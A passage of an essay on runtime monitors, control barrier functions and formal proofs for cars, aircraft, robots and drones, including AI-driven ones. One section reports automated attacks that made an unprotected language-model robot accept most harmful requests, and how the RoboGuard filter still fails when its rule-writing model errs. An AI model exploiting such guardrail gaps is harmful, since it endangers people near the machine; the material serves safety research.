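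The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that obey the rule from the smaller set in which the machine can keep obeying it forever. The monitor must hand over control before the machine leaves the smaller set. For the car on the dry road at 30 m/s, that means at least 90 metres from the obstacle.

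As with the payments gate, the guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real machine departs significantly from the model, and that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. Their position is closer to the weak version of Emergence AI's claim than to the strong one.

A cautious monitor also interrupts the primary controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce these interruptions in mobile robots. The system has several backup controllers and calculates the states from which each can recover under current conditions, so it can leave the primary controller in charge for longer. It kept the robot safe in tests with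 injected faults, and it also protected a primary controller trained to imitate examples.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction than a complete switch. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function *h* of the machine's state. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

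d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the machine may approach quickly. The permitted rate of approach shrinks with *h* and reaches zero at the boundary. If the machine starts inside the safe set and always meets the condition, it never leaves.

Suppose a slow robot can change speed almost instantly, *h* is its distance from a wall in metres, and α(*h*) = *h*. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when it is two metres away, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away. If the model commands 1.5 m/s towards the wall at half a metre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, the closest permitted value. The filter does not change commands to back away.

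The car needs a different function because it takes time to stop. Ignoring reaction time, one choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. When the car brakes fully at rate *b*, both distances shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant and a car on the boundary (*h* = 0) stops just in time. If the formula assumes 6 m/s² but the wet road allows only 3 m/s², the calculated braking distance shrinks half as fast as the gap. For a car on the boundary, *h* then falls below zero, and no available command can prevent this.

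Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the safe set, and that the same condition then drives it back. That recovery is useful if the boundary is an altitude limit, but if the boundary is a wall, the system has already hit it.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a system based on this theory. In September 2024, a human pilot flew a modified F-16 fitted with the system and deliberately tried to break its limits. The system blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the jet nears a limit. It completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, and the jet stayed between those altitudes.

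The system also capped the load on the aircraft at 4 g, four times the force of gravity. The commands never exceeded the cap, but the measured load briefly did, by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and could have prevented the overshoots with a safety margin or a better model. The error was harmless here, but a similar one could matter a great deal when a robot is working a few centimetres from someone's hand.

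### What the ACAS X proofs cover

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It aims to prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It relies on a table of scores for possible instructions, and the table is too large to verify directly.

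Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, found a way round this. They used a machine-checked proof to establish the conditions under which each instruction is safe, then compared these conditions with the instructions the table would give in 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier instructions. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

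About 196 billion of the combinations had no earlier instruction in force. In roughly 15 billion of these, the table's choice did not meet the proved conditions, although another instruction would have. Many of these choices were harmless because ACAS X could correct them with a later instruction. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for such a correction, they found between 32 million and 899 million failures, depending on how they modelled the pilot. Because the conditions are cautious, not all of these failures are dangerous.

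Some of the behaviours were clearly unexpected. In one case, an instruction not to climb led the aircraft into a near-collision that its original path would have avoided. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour through simulation and was already correcting it.

The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying straight and that the pilot obeys within a set time. The comparison with the table also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It covers only the table's entries, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

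*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) covers encounters in which the other aircraft can change course. It proves that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other aircraft does within an assumed limit on its acceleration. The proof needs this limit because no strategy guarantees escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. The assumption is reasonable for two airliners, but a delivery drone could not rely on it against a hostile drone.

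People can also break a proof's assumptions without meaning harm. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an older collision warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes pilots follow the warning system does not cover cases where they follow the controller instead.

### Rules for self-driving cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a strong reason to want proofs for cars. It puts the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving. To show by testing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

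The three researchers, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules formalise common-sense principles such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". The aim is that a car never causes an accident. It may still be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that can be checked. Software could apply such conditions to a car driven by a neural network.

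For a car that follows another, RSS gives a minimum gap. If the rear car does not accelerate during its reaction time, the formula is the stopping distance from the earlier example minus the distance the front car covers while braking:

*vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *u* is the front car's speed and *B* is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from it. With both cars at 30 m/s on a dry road, the gap depends heavily on *B*:

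| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Gap the rear car must keep |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 34 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| No limit | 90 m |

If the rear car expects the front car to brake at no more than 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 12 m/s, or 42 km/h, even though it followed the rule exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails here. But a car that assumed no limit would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Someone has to judge how much risk is reasonable, because that can't be proved.

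Researchers have also checked part of RSS by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal model of the rules and a proof that cars following them do not collide. The proof covers only movement along the road, not sideways movements such as lane changes.

### Robots and drones run by AI models

For robots that take instructions in plain language, somebody or something has to turn those instructions and the robot's surroundings into precise rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, give this task to a second language model, which attackers cannot prompt directly. Their system, RoboGuard, works in four steps:

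1. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas.
2. The second model reads the robot's map of nearby places and objects, and turns the rules into specific ones in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of actions.
3. Ordinary software checks the robot's plan against these rules.
4. If the plan breaks them, the software replaces it with one that complies.

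Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. In simulation, the training of the robot's own model was enough for it to refuse nearly 99% of them, but an automated attack made the unprotected robot accept 92.3%. RoboGuard reduced that figure to 2.3%. On a real wheeled robot under attack, RoboGuard reduced it from 100% to zero. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

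The researchers prove that the final plan always obeys the temporal-logic rules. The remaining failures occurred because the second model wrote the wrong rules, for instance by not recognising that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when that model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it did not, although the proof held in both cases. RoboGuard's safety therefore depends partly on a language model's judgement, which Nitta wants to stop relying on.

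The same difficulty affects robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier function to such a model. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, other software draws an ellipsoid around it, and the barrier function keeps the robot's gripper outside the ellipsoid. The paper's theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified it correctly and enclosed it completely.

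These conditions are hard to meet. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for this filter in eight simulated scenarios. With the filter, the robot avoided collisions in an average of 75% of runs, up from 23% without a filter, but the rate ranged from 32% to 100% across scenarios. The collisions are consistent with the theorem, because either an assumption failed or the robot hit something in a way the theorem does not cover, such as with its elbow.

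*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. On the same benchmark, its filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. That improvement would be welcome in a factory, but the robot hit something in nearly one run in eleven, which is too often to leave it beside a child. The guarantee still holds only if the perception system never underestimates an obstacle's extent.

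Filtering a drone's actions does not always make it safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of keeping small drones apart when their satellite navigation is unreliable. Both use the same worst-case estimates of where the aircraft are. Overriding the learned controller's actions with a barrier function made no measurable difference to safety, but giving the controller the estimates and letting it respond cut near-collisions by 90%. The override looked only one step ahead and discarded the longer manoeuvres that the controller had learned in training. This is evidence that a simple filter cannot replace everything a well-trained controller does for safety.

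Simple limits are still useful on drones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes language models flying real drones. During one flight, a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, rejected a command from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model recovered in its next turn. The drones also have a radio kill switch that does not depend on the model or its server.

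### Harm that sensors cannot define

All these filters need a definition of harm based on things a machine can measure. In a home or hospital, that may be impossible. A humanoid robot makes the same movement whether it hands a kitchen knife to a cook or a toddler. A robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient, which a minimum-distance rule would forbid. Ravichandran and colleagues agree that robot safety is becoming "increasingly contextual, harder to define, and difficult to enforce".

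More detailed rules can cover some of these harms. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions, such as one that stops it from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. These checks rely on correct information about what each container holds, so they can approve a dangerous mixture if a bottle is mislabeled.

For cars, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on whether the car will avoid collisions, stay on the drivable road and be able to make its next manoeuvre. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the car able to finish its journey without entering restricted areas or using up its remaining budget. These checks would still not ensure that the destination is right, so a car could pass them all and take a patient to the wrong hospital.

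The reply is that narrow guarantees are still worth having. A 60-kilogram robot has 120 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s but only 7.5 joules at 0.5 m/s, so a speed limit makes collisions much less dangerous, whatever their cause. A drone that cannot come within five kilometres of an airport will not hit an airliner on the runway, even if its model makes an error, is hacked or acts maliciously. Like the daily cap on payments, these limits reduce the damage bad decisions can do.

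I think such limits work best when they need little perception. A robot can measure its own speed with sensors in its joints, and a drone can usually find its position by satellite. But a rule about children requires the robot to recognise a child, which today requires a neural network.

### What Emergence AI has tested

Verdict's report on Emergence AI's claim cites no test on a robot, drone or vehicle. Emergence World does not include braking distances or faulty sensors. AGENL and the company's automated prover concern software, and the company's reported pilots are in chip design and manufacturing.

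Chips are a poor guide to robots, even though both are physical objects. Manufacturers work hard to make each transistor behave like the simple switch in the designer's model, and they discard chips that fail. Nobody can make a wet road or the driver ahead match a model in the same way. Ammann's programme aims to certify combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but it plans to move towards physical systems only as its tools mature. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That is good evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a machine's software, but not that they can prevent collisions.
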